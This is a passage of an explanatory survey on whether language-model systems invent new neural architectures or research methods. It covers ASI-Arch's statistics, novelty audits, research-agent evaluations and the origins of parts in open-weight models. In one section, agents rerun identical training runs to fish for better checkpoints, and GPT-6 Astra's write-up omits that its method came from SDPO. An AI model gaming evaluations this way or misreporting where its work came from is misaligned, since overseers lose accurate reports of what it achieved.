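Few projects have systematically checked whether architectures designed by language models are new. The best-known exception is ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design architectures for other language models. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 105 designs that improve on their starting point. They also estimate where the ideas came from.

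### What ASI-Arch searched

ASI-Arch works on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token, so the work only doubles. The system started from DeltaNet, a human design that stores a matrix $S$ and updates it by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

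where $k_t$ is a key, $v_t$ is the value to store under it and $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. If the memory returns 3, the new value is 5 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, it will return 4 afterwards (for a key of length 1).

Language models fill all three roles in the loop. The researcher proposes a change and writes the code. The engineer trains the network, sends faulty code back for revision and stops runs that are going badly. The analyzer explains the result, using the scores of the design's parent and siblings to guess which part of the change mattered. It also describes the design's remaining weakness, and the system looks for a matching entry in a memory of about 150 ideas that a language model extracted from nearly 100 papers written by humans. The system shows that entry to the researcher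 before the next attempt.

Each candidate's fitness is an average of three scores:

$$F=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{loss})+\sigma(\Delta_{bench})+J\big]$$

The first two terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark accuracy, each scaled to between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid. $J$ is a score from a language model that grades the design's novelty, complexity and efficiency as well as its results, so a third of the fitness is a judgment that nobody can check by running the network.

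People narrowed the search considerably in advance. The researcher's prompt called for a "breakthrough" and bold changes, but the result had to be a layer that could replace DeltaNet's in an otherwise unchanged model, with the same inputs, outputs and training procedure. The system also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the layer had access to the words it was supposed to predict. That assumption is nearly always right for such a result, but the search would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

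ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs with about 20 million parameters each, trained on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. After removing the overly complicated ones, the team trained about 400 at 340 million parameters, and 105 passed. Five of those went on to a final test at 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens.

### How large the gain is

The final score is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. Mamba2 is a competing human design.

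| Model | Designer | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 46.54 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | People | 47.84 | 51.38 |
| Best new design | ASI-Arch | 48.51 | 52.01 |

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues describe the best design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's. The gains at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.97 and 0.34 points, match that claim, but the ratio of two such small differences is very unstable. The ratio would have been about 2 if DeltaNet had scored 0.3 points lower, and about 17 if it had scored 0.3 points higher.

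Swings of that size are quite possible. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds, and benchmark accuracy varied greatly between them, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. The spread was roughly 2 to 4 points, which is more than usually separates one architecture from another. A standard deviation $s$ of about one point per benchmark would fit that spread. If the errors on the eight benchmarks are independent, the gap between two models' averages has a standard deviation of

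$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{8}}=\frac{s}{2}$$

or about half a point. The lead of 0.63 over Mamba2 is then 1.3 standard deviations, and the lead of 0.97 over DeltaNet is 1.9. Neither would be convincing even for a design chosen in advance, and this one was the best of five.

Results at 340 million parameters are available for all five finalists, not only the best. Text perplexity and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, vary less between seeds than the other measures. All five designs had lower perplexity than Mamba2 (26.37 to 26.80, compared with 27.08), but Mamba2 beat all five on HellaSwag. The improvement over DeltaNet looks more solid, although more than half of the best design's lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Every model in the comparison did worse on BoolQ than a program that always answers "yes". ASI-Arch probably improved on DeltaNet, but there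 is no good evidence that it beat Mamba2.

Results at small scale predicted results at larger scale poorly. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score at 20 million parameters but ranked near the middle at 340 million. The design that ranked first at 340 million had scored only slightly above the human baselines at 20 million. The designs' advantage in training loss usually shrank at the larger size. For ContentSharpRouter, one of the five finalists, the advantage over Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, fell from 0.255 to 0.054.

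The new designs also train more slowly than the baselines and use more memory, so a comparison with equal computing resources would have given DeltaNet and Mamba2 more training. The models were trained on 15 billion tokens, only about 12 per parameter, whereas large commercial models train on trillions. Nobody has published a test of these designs near that scale.

Larger training runs might or might not show an advantage for ASI-Arch's designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a sequel to the seed experiment, covers 64 training runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Several differences between architectures that were barely visible in smaller runs became clear. One human-designed addition, Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, saved about 30% of the training tokens at the largest size. ASI-Arch's designs may therefore have a real advantage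 that doesn't show at 1.3 billion parameters, but whoever calls them state of the art has to demonstrate it.

In the revised paper, the team reran the search twice with a newer language model, for 120 designs each time. The best fitness scores were within 4% of each other, so the search is repeatable. A third run used papers chosen by GPT-5.5 instead of by people and did about as well, so the search doesn't depend on a hand-picked reading list. But the team didn't repeat the final training in these runs, and the fitness score includes the language model's rating, so the runs don't show whether the accuracy gains are larger than the noise.

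### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model assign the ideas in each design to one of three origins. In the best designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from human-written papers in the system's memory, 44.8% came from the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 6.6% were original.

All five finalists keep DeltaNet's update rule, run other paths beside it (mostly short and long convolutions), and add gates that set how much each path contributes. Most of the 105 designs have "Gate", "Router" or "Fusion" in their names. PathGateFusionNet, the best at 340 million parameters, first splits the weight between a direct copy of the input and the other paths, then splits the remainder among short-range, long-range and DeltaNet paths.

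FusionGatedFIRNet and HierGateNet are both recombinations on the four-level scale. FusionGatedFIRNet replaces the usual softmax gate, whose weights must add up to one, with independent sigmoid gates. Two paths with equal scores of 2 would each get a weight of 50% from softmax but 88% from the sigmoid gates, so the model can use both at nearly full strength. This is a sensible change, but the LSTM has had independent sigmoid gates since the 1990s. HierGateNet guarantees every path a minimum weight so that none falls out of use during training. Designers of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, had long used penalties for a similar purpose.

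The 6.6% of ideas classed as original are those that seem to come from neither the stored papers nor the experiments. Some of them may not be new to the world, because the stored papers are a small part of the literature and the language model that wrote the designs was trained on far more of it. It may have reproduced ideas from papers outside the collection.

The 44.8% may include new mechanisms as well as standard remedies. If the analyzer finds that a gate keeps shutting off one path and suggests a minimum share for that path, the language model that assigns the labels can credit the suggestion to an experiment whether or not anyone had published it before.

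### From "AlphaGo moment" to a revised paper

The first version appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. In the abstract, the team called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research, compared its designs to Move 37 (a surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol), and announced a scaling law for scientific discovery. The October 2026 version has a plainer title, and its abstract contains none of those claims. The number of designs described as state of the art fell from 106 to 105.

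Readers had been sceptical from the start. The LessWrong thread *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* opens with a complaint about the "absurdly boastful" title. One commenter there attributed the winning scores to random variation, and another thought it was too early to say. On Hacker News, Jimmc414, who had posted the paper there, thought it could matter as much as the transformer paper if others reproduced it. Someone replied that a true AlphaGo moment wouldn't need its own inventors to make the comparison. The seed experiments show that the suspicion about random variation was reasonable, though it applies more to the ranking against Mamba2 than to the whole result.

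### One novel design in 72

In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited novelty in a different field, computer hardware design. They gave four language-model agents 20 tasks, such as choosing which data a processor should keep in its cache, and measured the designs in simulators. Each agent attempted each task at three levels of help, from repeated simulator feedback to none.

Six of the tasks required the agents to write the mechanism as code, which gave 72 submissions. A submission counted as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known policies and adjust their parameters. One submission passed, a cache policy that GPT-5.5 wrote without any feedback.

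When a cache is full, the standard policy, LRU, removes the item that the processor has not used for longest. GPT-5.5's policy computed a scrambled number from the memory addresses and the current instruction, and removed the item with the highest number, with extra rules for neighbouring addresses and busy parts of the cache. It performed 0.91 times as well as LRU. Wang and colleagues explain that the scrambling discarded the information about recent use that makes LRU work.

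Even that one success is doubtful. Choosing a victim at random is an old textbook policy, and scrambling a number is a common way to imitate randomness, so a stricter judge might have rejected the design. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four agents under test. Each agent had only one run per task and level of help. The agents were asked only to beat the baseline, not to produce something novel, so an agent that reused a good known policy was doing what it was asked to do.

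The agents did that job well when they had feedback. With full support, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.74 times the baseline over all 20 tasks. In one task it wrote a program to try many settings of a chip that computes inside its memory, and found a legal configuration 18.75 times as good as the baseline. This gain came from tuning and was far larger than the gain from the novel cache policy.

### Architectures without a human search space

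Three other systems address the objection that people design the search space. The first, AgentNAS, has the language model design the space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes networks for a task, and the best one becomes a scaffold with up to 20 slots. The model then writes up to eight alternatives for each slot, which allows up to $8^{20}$ (about $10^{18}$) combinations. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for a good combination.

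AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, mostly outside ordinary image classification. On seven of the tasks, the language model received the data without being told what they were, and it identified the subject of only one. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the language model's design had an error of 45.08%. Evolution reduced this to 38.71% by swapping the later modules and adding a known normalisation step and activation function. The main results come from single runs. They show that a language model can take over part of the work that Bundy credited to the human designer of the search space, although it filled that space with familiar modules.

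*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses no slots and starts from scratch. It keeps every design in a family tree and has language models extend the most promising branch. It rates a branch by the average reward of its best few designs. If a branch's rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 and the system counts the top half, the rating is 0.85, while the plain average is 0.55. A branch can therefore keep a high rating despite failed experiments, but one lucky design can't keep a large branch's rating high for long.

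The system reached error rates of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than the other automated methods in the comparison, and it also beat the listed baselines on six sets of medical images. Yu and colleagues emphasise that nobody supplied a starting network or a search space. That is true of the code, which began as an empty tree, but the language model had already learned from the work of people who design neural networks. AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search started without such knowledge.

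The third system, Genesys, is the closest to ASI-Arch. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng et al., 2025) describes how it imitates the stages of research, including a literature search and a hostile review of each proposal. Genesys produced 1,162 language-model designs and trained 1,062 of them, with fewer designs trained at each larger size from 14 million to 350 million parameters. The best designs beat known ones such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. A design compared with a single equally good rival would win on six or more of nine benchmarks about a quarter of the time by chance.

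| System | What it searched | Main result | Check on novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | Replacements for a DeltaNet layer | 52.01 average accuracy, compared with 51.38 for Mamba2 | A language model labelled the origin of each idea |
| AgentNAS | Slots and modules written by a language model | Best on 11 of 17 tasks | No audit of predecessors reported with the main results |
| EvoTreeNAD | Any trainable network, from an empty start | 2.05% error on CIFAR-10 | Main tests measure accuracy |
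| Genesys | Language-model designs up to 350 million parameters | Ahead on 6 of 9 benchmarks | Literature search and automated review before training |

### What a convincing audit would need

Some projects measure novelty by comparing text. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, trained a language model repeatedly on its own best network designs and used a filter to keep out near-copies. The filter cuts each program into short overlapping pieces and compares the sets of pieces, $A$ and $B$:

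$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It rejects a program if this similarity exceeds about 0.9. Over 22 rounds it admitted 455 networks.

The similarity filter is a reasonable way to prevent duplicates, but it can misjudge whether a mechanism is new. Suppose two programs have 200 pieces each. If someone invents squared ReLU by changing one line, so that 195 pieces still match, the programs share 195 of 205 distinct pieces. Their similarity is 0.95, and the filter rejects the invention as a copy. If someone instead rearranges an old network and renames its variables, so that only 150 pieces match, the similarity is 150/250, or 0.6, and the filter accepts the old network as new. The filter also compares each program only with the project's own collection, not with all published work.

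A better audit would first identify which changes produce the gain, as the Primer team did. The auditors would then need to search for predecessors of only those changes, which is much less work than tracing every idea in 105 designs. They should also work from the code, because a design document may describe a mechanism that was never built. In one of the hardware tasks, Gemma's design document described a branch predictor with a single table, while the code it submitted combined two predictors and a third table that chose between them.

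The auditors' own error rate matters most when new ideas are rare. If they recognise a share $h$ of the new ideas and wrongly accept a share $f$ of the old ones, and they label a share $q$ as new, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

If the share of ideas labelled original, $q$, is ASI-Arch's 6.6%, and the labeller catches 90% of new ideas and wrongly accepts 5% of old ones, then the true share of new ideas, $p$, is 0.016/0.85, or about 1.9%, and most of the "original" labels are wrong. Auditors could measure both rates by mixing in cases with known answers, such as Swish, whose predecessor was hard to find, and mechanisms from papers published after the labelling model's training ended.

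They should also grade human designs the same way, without knowing which designs came from people. Otherwise there is no human figure to compare with the 6.6%, and the human figure may not be high. Gated DeltaNet, one of the baselines ASI-Arch had to beat, combines DeltaNet's update rule with the kind of forgetting used in Mamba2, so a strict auditor would call it a recombination.

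## What AI research agents have produced

The systems in the last two sections looked for better answers to a problem that people had set. An AI research agent is a language-model system that takes over more of the work by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reporting results over many steps. Its output often has no single score, so researchers have turned to peer review, expert ratings, contests with a human record, and the laboratories' own statistics. Most of these measure speed or quality, and few measure novelty.

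### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024 with academic partners, is the best-known research agent. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the newer version. A language model first builds an archive of research ideas on a given theme and discards those too similar to papers in an online database. The system then writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments. At each step it either repairs a broken program or extends one that another language model rates as promising. It gets a prototype running, tunes the hyperparameters, runs the main experiments, and removes parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Finally, it writes the paper, and an automated reviewer scores it.

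The team submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team then withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as planned.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical ones would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance, and on average about two would have been accepted. The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code worked. Nobody edited the papers, so the experiment shows that the system can write a passable workshop paper, but not how often it does.

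The successful paper tested an extra term in the training loss that was meant to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't help. The workshop had asked for negative results, so this was no reason to reject the paper, but it means the system's best-reviewed work contains no method that improves anything. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

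Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the 2024 version of the system and found that its novelty check labeled familiar techniques as new, including micro-batching, which splits each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. Five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors.

Lu and colleagues found that newer language models produced better papers, and they expect future versions to be much more capable. The scores behind this trend come from the automated reviewer. On papers published after its training data ended, that reviewer has about the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers, where balanced accuracy is

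$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\text{share of good papers rejected})+(1-\text{share of bad papers accepted})\big]$$

and "good" means that the conference accepted the paper.

| Reviewer | Good papers rejected | Bad papers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated | 17% | 52% | 66% |

The automated reviewer and human reviewers make opposite mistakes, and the automated reviewer's leniency is worse for screening machine-written papers. If 10 papers in 100 deserved acceptance, it would accept about 8 of them along with 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. With human error rates, the figure would be 24%. The trend may well be real, but it shows only that a lenient reviewer rates the newer papers higher.

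### Ideas rated before and after execution

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford compared research ideas instead of finished papers. In 2024 they had 49 researchers in natural language processing write ideas, and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but rated the model's slightly lower for feasibility. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

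In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting short papers. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's ideas no longer led, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

The language model dated from 2024 and the topics were mostly about prompting, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. But the drop is still a good reason to distrust novelty ratings based on a proposal alone, such as those in ASI-Arch's fitness score.

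### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model usually receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own GPUs.

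The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering had gone well, however. The agents repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no help. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' starting ideas were also reasonable, and both authors noticed that these resembled their own first approaches. Their testing was weaker. An agent would begin with its most ambitious hypothesis, try it on a small or hand-made dataset, drop it when it failed and move on to something safer. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six statistics, found no useful signal in any of them, and concluded that there was none. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference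 "a huge leap".

A language model acting as referee rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not redesign the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all of the same failures. The study still covers only two research questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The results bear mainly on quality. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as on any other criterion. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these and how much on improving well-defined scores, a task agents do better.

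*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a second test of this kind, which produced a numerical result. The research institute Epoch AI asked agents for a new post-training method, a way to train a language model further after it has learned from large amounts of text. It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

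Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, and 15% after the evaluators adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, "purely to fish for better checkpoints", as Fable described it. The best of five identical runs will on average score more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a useless method can look like progress. Kirgis and colleagues found no such gaming, perhaps because a paper has no single number to inflate.

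Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but did not mention SDPO in its write-up, so anyone who trusted the write-up would have credited Astra with inventing the method. Astra still did not match the original SDPO, so these agents also have difficulty carrying out known ideas.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The Muon optimizer came out of it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses its history as a test. For each of 19 records, an agent receives the previous record's program and has to match the improvement that people made next. The score is

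$$\frac{t_{old}-t_{agent}}{t_{old}-t_{new}}$$

where $t_{old}$ and $t_{new}$ are the training times of the two human records. If these are 10 and 8 minutes and the agent gets to 9.6, it has recovered 20% of the speed-up. Without hints, the agents of 2025 recovered no more than about that. They struggled even when the task came with pseudocode or a description of the improvement.

More recent scores come from a track of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930. That agent and a second one using GPT-5.5 had used about 10,000 training runs. The agents could read other people's submissions, and Opus's best program relied on a variant of Muon that a human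 contestant had published. When the team allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect, which trains AI models, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in August, without internet access. Its write-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was by then 2,600.

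| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, so the ranking of models with similar results means little. Fable's best run lasted almost nine days and GPT-5.5's about one, but Fable also led when budgets were equal.

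None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the models found similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more thoroughly. They repeated borderline tests, retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, examined Muon's equalising step, which with its usual constants left some directions scaled by 0.68 and others by 1.13. The agent found constants that brought all of them within 0.1% of 1, but rejected them because the training loss was slightly higher.

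Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and could not tell whether the contest or the models caused it. The contest is a plausible cause, since it permits only a narrow range of changes and rewards small gains.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the agents' contributions with human ones by grading all 77 records set on the main track between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them credit an AI agent alongside a person. Those four made real improvements, such as a faster calculation of the loss, but all adapted or imported existing ideas.

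This is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. Only a third of the records since January 2025 rested on an idea invented in the contest. If agents invented at the same rate, four records in a row would still lack an invention 20% of the time (0.67⁴). Old ideas also sped up training more than new ones did. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. METR's analyst graded the records with help from Claude Code, and the contest's history leaves out failed attempts by both people and agents.

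### Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model

Agents have also trained a much larger model than the speedrun's, which has only 124 million parameters. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), agents at Amazon post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public contest on logic puzzles. In each round, eight agents started from the same program, which people had written and checked. One ran it unchanged to measure the noise, and the others each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then summarised the results, and a separate one used the summary to plan the next round of research.

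| Round | Main changes | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (human-written recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Training schedule and optimizer settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combinations of earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | More training on the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalanced data, new rule for picking the final model | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system placed 8th of about 4,000 entries, with a final score just below the top human score of 0.87. This is good evidence of quality at a scale where each experiment takes a lot of compute.

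Shi and colleagues also claim a discovery, which they describe as the system revising what counted as evidence. In round 3, the internal score jumped while the leaderboard score barely moved, so the system stopped pursuing the internal score and looked for changes that might even lower it. But people had given the system fixed rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch the gap between the two scores. Noticing that a model has overfitted to an internal test is also routine. The team ran the campaign only once, and the final score is not a fully independent test because the leaderboard guided each round.

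The changes were tuning and standard data work. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result to compare against, so those runs show only that the process works at that size.

### What the laboratories report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In a November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks alone. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of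 those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI cautions that the success rate may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers have learned to delegate what agents do well, the rate would rise without any change in the agents.

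Anthropic reports that its models' ability to speed up a small training program grew from about 3 times to about 52 times between 2025 and 2026. A gain of that size is possible only when the original code is slow. AlphaEvolve saved 1% of Gemini's training time by improving code that engineers had already worked on.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

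| Measurement | Who judged the results | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's success rate on research tasks | OpenAI | Quality and speed |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Anthropic, by timing the program | Speed |
| Anthropic's work on alignment failures | Anthropic | Quality |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's models | Share of work done |

None of these figures measures novelty, since a company could automate most of its research tasks while people supplied every important idea. Outsiders also see only what the companies choose to publish. METR (2026) warned in a July note that reports of AI contributions to research favour successes and are hard to weigh against human effort.

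### Who had the ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra

According to the November report, OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the main phase of training on text) credited people with all of these ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, Infobae reports that some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had supplied the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

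This is the closest documented case of a machine-originated method in a frontier model, though the evidence is a few people's recollections of joint work. A modification that makes someone else's failing idea work can be very valuable, but it would usually count as tuning or recombination. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop".

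The best public outputs of research agents reach recombination on the four-level scale. The speedrun programs are at this level because they combine known optimizer techniques, while A-Evolve-Training's recipe is mostly tuning. The AI Scientist's paper has no working mechanism to grade. Fable's work in a race to train an image classifier may be an exception. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable with innovations, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. A thorough search for predecessors would be needed before any of Fable's changes could count as a new component.

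doubleAI made a more ambitious claim in November 2026. Its *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* describes an agent that inspects a network mid-training, diagnoses what it is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture while training continues. So far the claim rests on the company's own account.

The other claim comes from Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators, who wrote that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model by editing its weights directly, raising its score on a mathematics test sixfold, and had set the weights of a Go-playing network without training it. Designing weights this way would contradict a core assumption of deep learning if it worked for large models, but the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times, in *AI models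 can tinker with one another’s brains*, that Astra had probably learned the skill from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

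## What deployed models owe to automated search

Developers of large language models must settle on a design before they pay for the training run, and they usually choose from parts that other people invented. Which machine-found parts they keep is therefore a check on the inventors' claims. Open-weight models are the best evidence of these choices because their developers release the trained weights and usually describe the architecture in a technical report.

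### Where the parts come from

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the code of language models in the Hugging Face transformers library, a widely used public collection. Of the 48 architectures that joined the library in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Meta's Llama. Some of this is because the library's maintainers began, around 2024, to write new models as edits of old ones. Even so, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's in only four lines, apart from a switch that is off by default.

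A short table can therefore cover much of the field. This one draws on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from NVIDIA, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) from Liquid AI, and *ArchSpace* (2026), which gives the layouts of Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token in the KV cache, and several of the parts exist to shrink that cache.

| Part | What it does | Used in | First source | Origin |
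|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several attention heads share keys and values | Qwen3.5, LFM2 | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | People |
| Sliding-window attention | Limits each token to nearby ones | OLMo 3 | Child and colleagues, 2019 | People |
| Compressed sparse attention | Merges stored entries and reads only some of them | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, 2026 | People |
| Gated DeltaNet | Replaces the cache with a fixed-size memory | Qwen3.5 | Songlin Yang and colleagues, 2024 | People |
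| Mamba | Also keeps a fixed-size memory | Nemotron 3 | Gu and Dao, 2023 | People |
| Rotary position encoding (RoPE) | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | Qwen3.5, OLMo 3, LFM2 | Su and colleagues, 2021 | People |
| RMSNorm | Rescales each vector to a standard size | Qwen3.5, OLMo 3, LFM2 | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | People |
| SwiGLU | Gates the feed-forward layer | Qwen3.5, OLMo 3, LFM2 | Shazeer, 2020 | Mixed |
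| Squared ReLU | Activation function | Nemotron-H | So and colleagues, 2021 | Search |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of many sub-networks | DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, largest LFM2 | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | People |
| Hyper-connections | Widen the residual connection into several streams | DeepSeek-V4 | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | People |
| Muon | Optimizer | DeepSeek-V4, GLM 5, Kimi K3 | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | People |

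"People" here means that nobody has reported finding the part by search. The developers of the parts from 2026 may have had help from AI assistants that they didn't mention. Citations also don't always identify the first source. The Qwen3 and LFM2 teams credit query-key normalisation, another common part, to a 2023 paper, but Alex Henry and colleagues had published a version under the same name in 2020.

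Copying explains only some of these choices, because some developers test a part before adopting it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, in which each row of the memory decays at its own rate, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. The DeepSeek team found that Muon worked better when it treated each attention head's query weights as a separate matrix, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites the GLM 5 and Kimi K3 teams for the same finding. In both cases, people designed both the original method and the improvement.

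### SwiGLU and squared ReLU

SwiGLU is the most widespread part with any connection to search. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes the layer out as

$$MLP(x)=W_{down}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)\odot W_{up}\,x\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the gate's input is 3 and the other branch gives 2, the result is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. With a gate input of −5, it is about −0.07, so the gate has almost closed.

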